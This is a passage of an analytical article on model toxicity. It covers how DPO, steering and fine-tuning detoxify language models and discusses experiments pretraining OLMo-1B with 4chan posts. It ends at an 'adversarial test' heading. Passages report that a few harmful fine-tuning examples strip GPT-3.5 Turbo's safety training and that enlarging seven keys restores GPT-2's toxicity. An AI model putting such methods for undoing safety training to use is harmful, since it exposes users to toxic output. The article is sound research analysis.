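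Later work found that quieting a few toxic neurons is only a small part of what DPO does. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model the activity levels those neurons had after DPO, which reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. About half of these shifts pushed the model's internal state away from toxicity, while the others pushed it towards toxicity. The weights again barely changed, so the finding that DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place has held up in larger models.

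In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed how easily later training can undo safety training. They fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that got the worst rating.

Ten explicitly harmful training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo obey almost any harmful instruction. Harmless data also did damage. After one pass through Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing in 1,000 safety examples helped only partly, lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 22.1%. These numbers measure compliance with harmful requests, not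 whether the models also became ruder.

### Control the concept or keep it out?

Drawing on these studies, Li and colleagues suggest that if post-training can't remove what a model has learned about toxicity, developers should strengthen that knowledge during pretraining so that the model can better detect toxic text as it generates it. Results from Yang and colleagues lend this some support. They edited neuron activity according to how each neuron aligned with a toxicity direction. Without changing any weights, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though one of two measures of text quality fell slightly. Such methods need a usable toxicity direction, and more toxic pretraining data might provide a better one.

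The same findings support the opposite conclusion. If safety training only covers up a toxic mechanism, and a school's homework assistant can uncover it by accident, it would be safer if the mechanism never formed. Qi and colleagues suggest stricter selection of pretraining data as one remedy, though they doubt it could prevent every failure. Lee and colleagues ask whether future methods could eliminate the toxic regions instead of bypassing them.

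Neither study can settle this, because neither varied the pretraining data. The answer depends largely on whether a filter can keep a model from learning about toxicity. Even with the strictest filter that Longpre and colleagues tried, the model still often wrote toxic text. A normal filter probably leaves a model that has learned about toxicity, but less well. Such a model could still write toxic text without having learned enough for precise control.

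Strengthening a model's concept of toxicity is also risky, because a clear toxicity direction might help an attacker as much as the developer. Lee and colleagues restored GPT-2's toxicity by enlarging only seven keys, which they found with the same classifier direction they had used to suppress toxicity.

### Objections to co-design

One objection is that modern post-training is thorough enough to outweigh the effects of the pretraining data. *Llama 2* is good evidence for this. Between 21% and 26% of the base models' responses to ToxiGen prompts were toxic, compared with at most 0.02% of the finished models' responses.

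But if post-training brings every model to zero, filtering doesn't make the finished model less toxic either, and the developer would have given up some capability for nothing. The remaining question, which Meta's third reason addresses, would be which base model takes less work to make safe. A model that scores zero on one test may still give unacceptable responses. After several rounds of improvement, each of Meta's testers still found, on average, about one prompt every two hours that drew such a response from the 7-billion-parameter model.

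Some effects of pretraining also seem to survive post-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's. Fine-tuned models with the same base were more alike in their biases than those with the same instruction data.

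This shows that post-training doesn't erase everything, but it's weaker evidence about toxicity, because developers train models specifically not to be toxic, whereas nobody designed these instruction datasets to remove the framing effect. The two base models also differ in size and architecture, not only in data.

A more serious objection is that people may not use the model as its developer finished it. Someone may use the base model directly, or train the finished model further, as anyone can once the weights are public. Suppose that later training undoes a share $s$ of the reduction in toxicity, and that this share is the same with or without filtering. Filtering then makes the model worse only if

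$$(1-s)(r_U-r_F) > t_U-t_F.$$

With the thorough method in the invented example, the unfiltered model ends up less toxic only if $14(1-s) > 10$, where $s$ is the share of the reduction that later training undoes. The filtered model is therefore less toxic once $s$ exceeds about 29%. If later training undoes half the reduction, the filtered model ends up at 24 and the unfiltered one at 27. For people who use the base model directly, $s$ is 1, so the filtered model is always less toxic.

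Real values of $s$ vary widely. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) gives toxicity rates for Llama 3.1 8B of 7.8% as a base model, 4.1% after Meta's post-training and 7.3% after the researchers fine-tuned it further, which undid 86% of the reduction. For Llama 2 7B, the rates were 9.3%, 6.3% and 5.8%, so further fine-tuning undid none of the reduction. This qualifies the first premise of the co-design argument. A developer who controls how people use the model can judge the finished model, but one who releases the weights should also judge it after other people have changed it.

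The last objection is that developers have to choose the pretraining data months before post-training begins, so they can't optimise it for any better post-training methods developed in the meantime. However, filtering also relies on a guess about future post-training, since it assumes that the filter's early advantage will last. A developer could instead pretrain small models on several datasets, try a few post-training methods on each, and prefer data that does well with most of them.

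Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether checks on the base model, which take less compute, can predict performance after fine-tuning. They pretrained 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model with different data or a different training task, then fine-tuned them all on the same question-answering and reasoning tasks. The base model with the lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in fewer than 40% of the 1,225 possible pairs, which is worse than guessing.

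Much of this failure probably comes from the differing pretraining tasks. Some versions were trained to fill in missing passages, which prepares a model less well for predicting the next token but may prepare it better for fine-tuning. Other checks worked much better. On commonsense reasoning, perplexity picked the wrong model in 69% of pairs, while testing each base model on questions after a few worked examples picked the wrong one in 31%. Combining several checks reduced the error to about 25%.

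These checks predict a model's accuracy but not its toxicity. Designing pretraining and post-training together would be far more practical if developers had a similar check for how easily a base model can be detoxified. One candidate is how clearly the model represents toxicity internally, which developers can measure before any post-training.

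## How could toxic data make toxicity easier to remove?

In Li and colleagues' geometric explanation of their result, a language model represents toxicity as a direction in its internal activations, and a developer can make the model less toxic by pushing its activations the opposite way. If the model saw little toxic text in pretraining, this direction overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so a hard push damages them too. More toxic text should make the toxicity direction more separate, so that pushing against it does less harm. The evidence is much stronger for some steps of this argument than for others.

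### Features as directions

While a model reads a text, it holds a list of numbers for each token, its activations. If there are 1,024 numbers, each list is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Many researchers think that models represent a feature of the text, such as "this is French" or "this is an insult", as a direction in that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activations $h$ as a sum over features,

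$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i,$$

where $x_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present and $W_i$ is its direction. Some of the evidence comes from older systems that gave each word a single list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen".

If all the feature directions were at right angles, a developer could turn one feature down without affecting the others. But a space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 such directions, and a language model probably has many more features than that. The model can still fit them in because the space has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, any feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly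 active too.

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in tiny networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then try to restore it. For a purely linear network, the loss is roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum penalises the network for leaving features out, and the second for letting them overlap. A linear network never gains from overlap, so it keeps the most important features and drops the rest. Adding a step that turns negative outputs into zero changes this, because the network can then discard small amounts of interference. Overlap becomes worthwhile for features that are rarely active at the same time.

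The experiment most relevant to toxicity had five features and two dimensions. When every feature was active 5% of the time, the network arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues then varied how often one feature was active. The other features' directions moved away from its direction as it became more common and closer as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution was to stop representing it.

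*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, says that in general, frequent or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare or unimportant ones together does less harm to the model's performance. Toxicity would be rare in a heavily filtered dataset. However, Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

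### Why overlap makes steering costly

Suppose that $v_T$ is the direction for toxicity, with length 1, and that a developer subtracts $\alpha v_T$ from the activations. Another feature with direction $v_j$ then changes by

$$-\alpha\,(v_T\cdot v_j),$$

where $v_T\cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If medical vocabulary had a cosine of 0.1 with toxicity, removing 10 units of toxicity would also remove 1 unit of medical vocabulary. At a cosine of 0.8 it would remove 8 units, and the model might struggle to discuss anatomy. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of steering, gives superposition as one reason why steering one attribute can affect others.

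Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert .$$

An entanglement of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another feature. The absolute value matters because two features can point in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks often arranged features in opposite directions, since negative interference is easy to discard. But this arrangement is bad for steering, because pushing the model away from one feature pushes it towards the other.

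When there are more features than dimensions, some entanglement is unavoidable. Take $N$ directions of length 1 in $M$ dimensions, with $N > M$. If we square the cosine of every direction with every direction, including itself, the squares always add up to at least $N^2/M$. Leaving out the $N$ comparisons of a direction with itself, each equal to 1, we have at least $N(N-M)/M$ spread over $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs. The largest squared cosine can't be smaller than the average one, so

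$$\max_{i\neq j}\,\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}.$$

This is the Welch bound. Li and colleagues' toy model has 12 features in 4 dimensions, so the bound is $\sqrt{8/44}\approx 0.43$. No arrangement gets that low, because every pair of directions would have to overlap equally, and four dimensions have room for at most six such directions. The best arrangement of 12 directions has a largest cosine of 0.5.

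The bound is much lower for a real model. As the number of features grows, the bound approaches $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. That limit is 0.5 for 4 dimensions but about 0.03 for 1,024. So a language model could in principle keep toxicity almost separate from its other features, even if it had millions of them.

### A toy model with one rare feature

To test whether more data makes a feature less entangled, Li and colleagues generated sequences from three Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before it. The chains shared four symbols but cycled through them in different orders. For example, one might repeat A, B, C, D and another A, C, B, D. Each chain could produce four distinct sequences, making 12 in all, and each sequence counted as a feature.

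The researchers then trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had four layers and four-dimensional activations. One chain contributed less data than the others. The researchers varied how much less, and trained ten networks with different random seeds on each dataset. They then looked for each feature's direction by training a probe, a simple linear classifier, to recognise the feature from the activations.

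The features from the two common chains had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Those from the rare chain started higher, and their entanglement fell sharply towards that average as their share of the data grew. The theory predicts this fall, but it was at most about 0.2, because entanglement can't exceed 1. With more data, the rare features were still very entangled, about as much as the common ones.

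The high average may be due to the artificial data, in which each sequence comes from only one chain. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that features that never occur together are especially well suited to superposition, because they can't interfere with each other by being active at once. But toxicity can occur with other features, as in a toxic comment about medicine. In the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, networks tended to use perpendicular directions for features that occur together. Toxicity may therefore be less entangled in a language model than the toy experiment suggests, which would leave less entanglement for toxic data to reduce.

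Li and colleagues also did not steer the toy networks, so their experiment is evidence that rare features are more entangled, but it doesn't show that reducing entanglement makes steering less harmful.

### How much data does a feature need?

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of frequency in real language models, though for facts rather than toxicity. For about two dozen factual relations, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument, it counts how often the two related terms, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", appeared together in the pretraining data.

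They then tested whether the model represented the relation linearly. Let $s$ be the model's activations for the subject, Miles Davis, and $o$ its activations when it is about to name the object, the trumpet. Merullo and colleagues used eight examples of each relation to fit a single linear map,

$$o \approx Ws + b,$$

and used the map to edit the activations for Miles Davis so that the model would say he played the guitar. If such edits usually work, the map describes something the model relies on, not just a pattern in its activations.

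The success rate of these edits had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the terms appeared together. On average, the success rate passed 90% for relations whose terms had appeared together about 1,000 times in the data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in pretraining.

Below the threshold, a model may be able to recall a fact without representing it in a way that is easy to edit. Each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average in the training data. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. A model trained on filtered data might similarly be able to identify insults without having a toxicity direction that a developer can use.

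However, Merullo and colleagues observed frequencies without changing them, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. Their thresholds also seem too low to explain a benefit from adding large amounts of toxic text. Li and colleagues' clean dataset has about 20 billion tokens, so even if only one in 10,000 came from toxic text, it would contain two million such tokens. Toxicity is much broader than one fact about Miles Davis and may need many more examples, but nobody has measured a threshold for it.

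### How inference-time intervention works

Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention (ITI) for detoxification. Kenneth Li had developed this steering method earlier, with other colleagues, to make models more truthful (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023, *Inference-Time Intervention*). ITI changes the output of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several heads, and each head adds separately to the model's activations.

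The developer starts with texts labelled as toxic or harmless, runs them through the model and records every head's output at the last token. A separate probe for each head then learns to tell the two kinds of text apart. The probe estimates the probability that a text is toxic as

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}},$$

where $x$ is the head's output and $\theta$ contains the probe's weights. The developer tests the probes on texts held back from training, ranks the heads by accuracy and keeps only the best ones. Those are the heads that ITI will change.

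Each chosen head also needs a direction to push along. This can be the probe's own direction or the line between the average output for toxic text and the average output for harmless text. While the model writes, ITI adds a fixed push to each chosen head at every token:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\sum_{h} Q_l^h\Big(\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l)+\alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\Big).$$

Here $x_l$ is the state entering layer $l$. The matrix $P_l^h$ converts it to the smaller space in which head $h$ works, $\mathrm{Att}_l^h$ brings in information from other tokens, and $Q_l^h$ converts the result back. Everything except the last term is the attention heads' normal computation. In the last term, $\theta_l^h$ is the chosen direction, which points away from toxicity, and is zero for heads that the developer doesn't modify. The standard deviation $\sigma_l^h$ measures how much the head's output normally varies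 along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. An $\alpha$ of 8 therefore moves the output by eight standard deviations.

Li, Patel and colleagues tested ITI on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, using questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the model's score for answers that are both truthful and informative, and its cross-entropy loss on ordinary text.

| Method | Score | Loss |
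|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5 | 2.16 |
| Best heads, random direction | 31.2 | 2.19 |
| Best heads, probe's direction | 34.8 | 2.21 |
| Best heads, difference between averages | 42.3 | 2.41 |
| All heads | 35.4 | 2.19 |

Steering only the chosen heads gave a higher score than steering all of them at the best strength the researchers found. Steering along the difference between averages was much more effective than using the direction the probe had learned for separating true answers from false ones. Stronger steering helped only up to a point, after which the model increasingly answered "I have no comment".

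For detoxification, Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention (ITI) to steer the 30 attention heads with the most accurate probes, at strengths of 4, 8 and 12. If pretraining on toxic text produces more heads with accurate probes, ITI has better places to intervene.

### What probes found in the larger models

Li and colleagues checked this in two versions of OLMo-1B. They pretrained one only on C4, and the other on the same amount of C4 plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions, to make up 25% of its data. They then took 8,960 ToxiGen texts that people had labelled as toxic or not, used four-fifths of them to train a probe on every attention head, and tested the probes on the rest.

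The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 4chan data (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, $p = 0.0002$). Li and colleagues give no unit for these figures, but it must be percentage points, because accuracy as a fraction can't rise by more than 1. The gain is small, given that with roughly 1,800 test texts the accuracy of a single probe is itself uncertain by about a point.

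An interval that narrow would also normally go with a far smaller $p$-value, so the two statistics may come from different tests. A test across the heads of two models shows that these two models differ, but it doesn't show that another pair trained the same way would differ as much. Heads in the same model are also not independent of each other.

But the average may not matter much, since ITI changes only the most accurate heads. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads in a model they describe as having 384, with 16 in each of 24 layers. Their plot of head accuracies has a "fatter" upper tail for the model trained on 4chan, meaning that more of its heads were unusually good at recognising toxicity. This supports their explanation better than the average does, though they do not say how many more of these heads it had.

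They also looked at which words lie closest to the toxicity direction. Using a public set of labelled comments from Jigsaw, they trained new probes on each layer's activations and picked the layer with the most accurate probe. They then listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors, which the model uses to choose its next token, were nearest to that probe's direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens among the 50 for the model trained only on C4 and about 11 for the one trained on 4chan.

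This is weak evidence, because a difference of 6 against 11 out of 50 could easily arise by chance and the count depends on what one considers toxic. Both lists consist largely of neutral words and fragments such as "buf" and "oly". The second list includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews". Those words may well predict toxicity on a forum full of antisemitism, but steering the model away from this direction might also make it less likely to mention Jews. Xu and colleagues found the same problem in detoxification methods that learn from biased labels.

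### Does a better probe mean easier steering?

Li and colleagues conclude that toxic data gives a model less entangled features for toxicity. But they measured entanglement only in the toy networks. In OLMo-1B they measured probe accuracy, which can be high even when features are entangled. Suppose toxicity has the direction $(1, 0)$ and medical vocabulary has the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. Their entanglement is 0.8, yet a probe with weights $(3, -4)$ gives 3 for toxicity and 0 for medical vocabulary. The probe separates them perfectly, even though pushing along the toxicity direction would badly damage medical vocabulary.

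An accurate probe doesn't guarantee that steering will work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The probes were over 93% accurate at every layer tested, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Steering worked at layers where the concept could already be decoded from the activations using the model's own output step. Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, how well a concept could be decoded this way had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked.

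Billa studied single-word answers, so the result may not apply directly to toxicity. If it does, Li and colleagues' list of nearby tokens is more relevant than their probe accuracies, because the list also compares a direction with the model's output vocabulary. However, the list is the weaker of their two results.

The link between overlap and side effects is also uncertain. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters towards one behaviour at a time, such as being concise. Another model then scored the effect on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a side effect, but the cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. The best of several refinements explained 23%.

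Part of the reason is that a cosine is the same in both directions, while side effects often aren't. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, likewise found that side effects depend on the combination of method, model and behaviour.

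These results suggest that reducing the largest cosine would prevent only some of the damage from steering. The theory that superposition makes steering harmful could still be right, because Ong and colleagues compared only 67 chosen behaviours. A language model has many more features, and a toxicity direction might overlap heavily with one they did not measure.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers another possible explanation for easier steering. Steering tends to work better when the differences between contrasting examples point in similar directions inside the model. Such directions also stabilize with fewer examples. A model that has seen many kinds of abuse might represent them more consistently, so that a single steering vector affects them all. This could make steering more effective even if toxicity overlapped with other concepts as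 much as before.

### Toxicity, or just 4chan?

The model trained on 4chan may have learned to recognise 4chan rather than toxicity. The forum has its own slang, subjects and format, so recognising a 4chan post helps a model predict the next word. Li and colleagues used 4chan as their only source of toxic text, so it is hard to tell which the model learned. A useful control would be a model trained on the same amount of civil text from a similar forum.

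The probe results count somewhat against this explanation. ToxiGen's statements are machine-written, mostly avoid slurs, and mention the same minority groups whether they are hateful or benign. A model that had only learned what 4chan posts look like would gain little on this test. The model trained on 4chan data might still have learned which claims about minorities are common there, but that is much closer to understanding hatred than to recognising a style. Welbl and colleagues added no 4chan posts, and their unfiltered model was still slightly better at detection, which also points to a more general effect.

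Longer training could also explain the better probes. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan data to it, which raised the total from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. Both models therefore saw the same amount of clean text, but the one with 4chan data got 28% more training, which might improve its probes for many concepts. Probing both models for something unrelated to toxicity, such as grammar, would help show whether the improvement is specific to toxicity.

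The steering results also test this mechanism. If toxic data made the toxicity direction less entangled, steering at the same strength should harm the model's general ability less. The table shows how much each strength of ITI raised the loss for the clean model and for a model trained on 10% 4chan data.

| Steering strength | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (4) | +0.03 | +0.03 |
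| Medium (8) | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Strong (12) | +0.28 | +0.61 |

At the same steering setting, the model trained on toxic data lost at least as much general ability as the other model, and about twice as much under medium or strong steering. This looks like the opposite of what the theory predicts, but the same setting may steer the two models by different amounts. ITI multiplies $\alpha$ by the standard deviation of the activations along the steering direction, which may be larger in a model that has seen more toxic text. If so, each setting would steer that model more strongly, reducing its toxicity further but also raising its loss. A fair comparison should therefore compare the two models' toxicity at a similar loss rather than at the same setting.

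## What happened when models were pretrained on 4chan posts?

Li and colleagues pretrained a model on data that was 10% 4chan posts. Before post-training, it was more toxic than a model pretrained only on clean data, but it was less toxic than that model after each of the four kinds of post-training they tried. The difference ranged from about 2 points out of 100 after supervised fine-tuning to about 20 after steering. On one of the two toxicity tests, though, much of the difference after steering disappears when we compare the models at the same loss.

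### The data and the models

Li and colleagues trained the clean model on 20.1 billion tokens of C4, and the other models on the same amount of C4 plus enough 4chan posts to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that no model would do worse merely because it was trained on less clean text. They report that the largest mixture had 25.7 billion tokens, but a 25% share would require 26.8 billion, so the real share was probably closer to 22%. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds, and each run took up to 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

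The models may also have been smaller than their name suggests. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes OLMo-1B as having 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers, whereas Li and colleagues describe their models as having 24 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers. A network of that shape would normally have fewer than half a billion parameters, so either the description is wrong or the models were less than half the expected size.

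The 4chan posts come from the forum's "Politically Incorrect" board. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues collected 134.5 million of them, written between June 2016 and November 2019, for *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). Li and colleagues treat the posts as almost completely toxic, but Perspective gave only 37% of them a toxicity score above 0.5. Some of the others are routine forum talk, such as "bump", which moves a thread back to the top of the board. Others express hatred in coded language that Perspective may miss. A dataset with a "10% toxic share" in this experiment might therefore be only about 4% toxic by Perspective's standard.

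### Capability barely changed

Adding 4chan posts did little harm to the base models' general ability. Their average score on eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge stayed between 0.51 and 0.52 for every mixture. The largest change was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score fell from 0.58 for the clean model to 0.50 for the model with 10% 4chan data. The model with 20% scored 0.57, so the drop was probably noise.

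Some of these tests could hardly have shown any harm, because the models scored close to chance. They got about 0.26 on ARC-Challenge, whose questions mostly have four possible answers, and about 0.52 on Winogrande, whose questions have two. Easier tests are better evidence. On SciQ, a set of science questions, every model scored 0.79 or 0.80. For comparison, the released OLMo-1B, which trained on about 100 times as much text, averaged 60.4% on the same eight tests, according to Groeneveld and colleagues.

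Li and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, this time using snapshots that had trained on the same number of tokens.

| 4chan share | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.2% |
| 5% | 31.5% |
| 10% | 32.1% |
| 15% | 32.4% |
| 20% | 32.8% |
| 25% | 31.4% |

At equal token counts, the model with 20% 4chan data had seen a fifth less C4 than the clean model but scored 1.6 points higher. Li and colleagues suggest that the forum's varied language helps a model learn. The gain is small and might not appear in another pair of training runs, but there is no sign that replacing some C4 with 4chan posts hurt the model. Models with more 4chan data were also steadily better at identifying whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic, which agrees with Longpre and colleagues' earlier finding that filtering out toxic data makes models worse at identifying toxicity.

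### Steering and prompting

The main result compares the clean model with the model trained with 10% 4chan data. Li and colleagues gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP in the table), then scored the responses with Perspective. They measured loss on web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

| Post-training | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
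|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Before post-training, the clean model was less toxic than the model trained with 4chan posts, scoring 8 points lower on ToxiGen and 15 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts. Weak steering lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score by 5 points and the other model's by 33, which left the model trained with 4chan posts 20 points below the clean one. The comparison is fair because weak steering raised both models' loss by 0.03.

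The 10% model lost more general ability at the stronger steering settings, so comparing the two models row by row makes it look better than it is. The next table compares them at equal loss instead. Where neither model was measured at exactly that loss, the score is estimated by drawing a straight line between the scores at the two nearest steering strengths.

| Loss | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RTP: clean | RTP: 10% 4chan |
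|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8 | 13.3 | 13.7 |

On ToxiGen, the 10% model's score is less than half the clean model's at every level of loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, it leads by about 4 points when steering is weak, but the lead disappears when steering is strong. The claim that toxic pretraining data improves the trade-off between toxicity and general ability is therefore well supported on ToxiGen but only partly supported on RealToxicityPrompts.

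One possible reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues trained their attention-head probes on ToxiGen statements. If they used the same probes for steering, only RealToxicityPrompts tested steering on unfamiliar material. Another possible reason is that ToxiGen concerns hostility towards minorities, which is probably what a model learns most about from this part of 4chan.

Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, yet asking for respectful text in the prompt lowered the 10% model's toxicity scores by about 20 points on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The same request lowered the clean model's score by 9 points on ToxiGen but did not improve it on RealToxicityPrompts.

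The instruction may have worked mainly as a clue about where the text came from. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe a model trained on two sources, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. To predict the next token, the model has to judge from the text so far which source it is reading. With C4 and 4chan as the two sources, let $q$ be the probability it gives to 4chan. Its prediction for a token $w$ is then a mixture of what would come next in each source:

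$$P(w) = q\,P_{\text{4chan}}(w) + (1-q)\,P_{\text{C4}}(w).$$

A hostile sentence about a minority would raise $q$, and the model would continue in 4chan's style. A formal paragraph about ethical guidelines would lower $q$.

This could explain most of the improvement, but probably not all of it. If the instruction completely stopped the 10% model from treating the text as 4chan posts, the model should write roughly as the clean model does after the same instruction, and score about 32 on ToxiGen and 31 on RealToxicityPrompts. It scored 29 and 25. A better grasp of toxicity would have to explain the remaining gap of 3 to 6 points, which is much smaller than the total drop.

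### Fine-tuning and preference training

Few developers rely on steering or a single prompt to detoxify a model, so Li and colleagues also tried SFT and DPO on models pretrained on up to 20% 4chan data.

| 4chan share | SFT: ToxiGen | SFT: RTP | SFT: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RTP | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
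| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

After SFT, the 4chan models were at best about 2 points less toxic than the clean one. The scores change smoothly with the 4chan share and follow the same pattern on both tests, so the effect may well be real. But it is too small to matter much in practice, and the 4chan models also had slightly higher loss. SFT also erased the clean model's original lead, which is useful to know for developers who want toxic data for another reason, such as better moderation.

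The DPO result is much stronger. DPO lowered the 10% model's toxicity score by 22 points on ToxiGen and by 33 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the clean model's score fell by less than 3 points on each test. Unlike strong steering, DPO reduced the two models' general ability equally, raising the loss of each by 0.11. The 10% model also scored lower on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO than after medium steering, and its loss was lower too.

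This may be the study's most important finding, because DPO is a common part of post-training and steering is not, but it is also the hardest to explain. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a general set of better and worse answers not aimed at toxicity. The better answers are presumably more polite, so DPO may have taught the 4chan models to avoid the forum's style. That should have lowered their toxicity only to about the clean model's level, yet they ended up far below it. Li and colleagues offer no separate explanation.

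The clean model may have responded poorly to DPO because the training pairs weren't focused on toxicity. Lee and colleagues used pairs that were, and DPO more than halved the toxicity of GPT-2, which had learned from ordinary web pages with no 4chan data added. So with the right pairs, a model can respond well to DPO without having seen much toxic text. The SFT data wasn't focused on toxicity either, since it consisted of general instructions and answers, including sets about code. With safety examples like those Meta used for Llama 2, both of the models that Li and colleagues compared might have ended up with near-zero toxicity.

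### How much 4chan data was best?

At all three steering strengths, toxicity on ToxiGen fell as the 4chan share rose to 10% and then increased, but even the models with the most 4chan data were less toxic than the clean one. With SFT and DPO, toxicity was lowest at 10% on RealToxicityPrompts and at 15% on ToxiGen, though the scores at those two shares differed by less than a point. The best share in this experiment was therefore around 10% to 15%.

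Li and colleagues chose the 10% model for their main comparison after seeing every model's ToxiGen results, which slightly biases the comparison in its favour. The choice probably matters little, because models trained with similar proportions of 4chan data also had low scores after DPO.

The theory of entanglement predicts the fall in toxicity but not the later rise. If more examples give toxicity a more separate direction, steering should keep getting easier, or at least not get harder. The simplest explanation is that adding 4chan posts makes the base model more toxic, so post-training has more to remove, while each further batch probably teaches it less about toxicity. At some point the extra toxicity would outweigh the extra control. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Li and colleagues list the relationship between frequency and steerability as an open question.

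There is no reason to expect the same share of 4chan posts to work best in a larger model or with other data. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment. They say they tested a share as high as 25% only to make sure they did not miss the best one.

### The adversarial test

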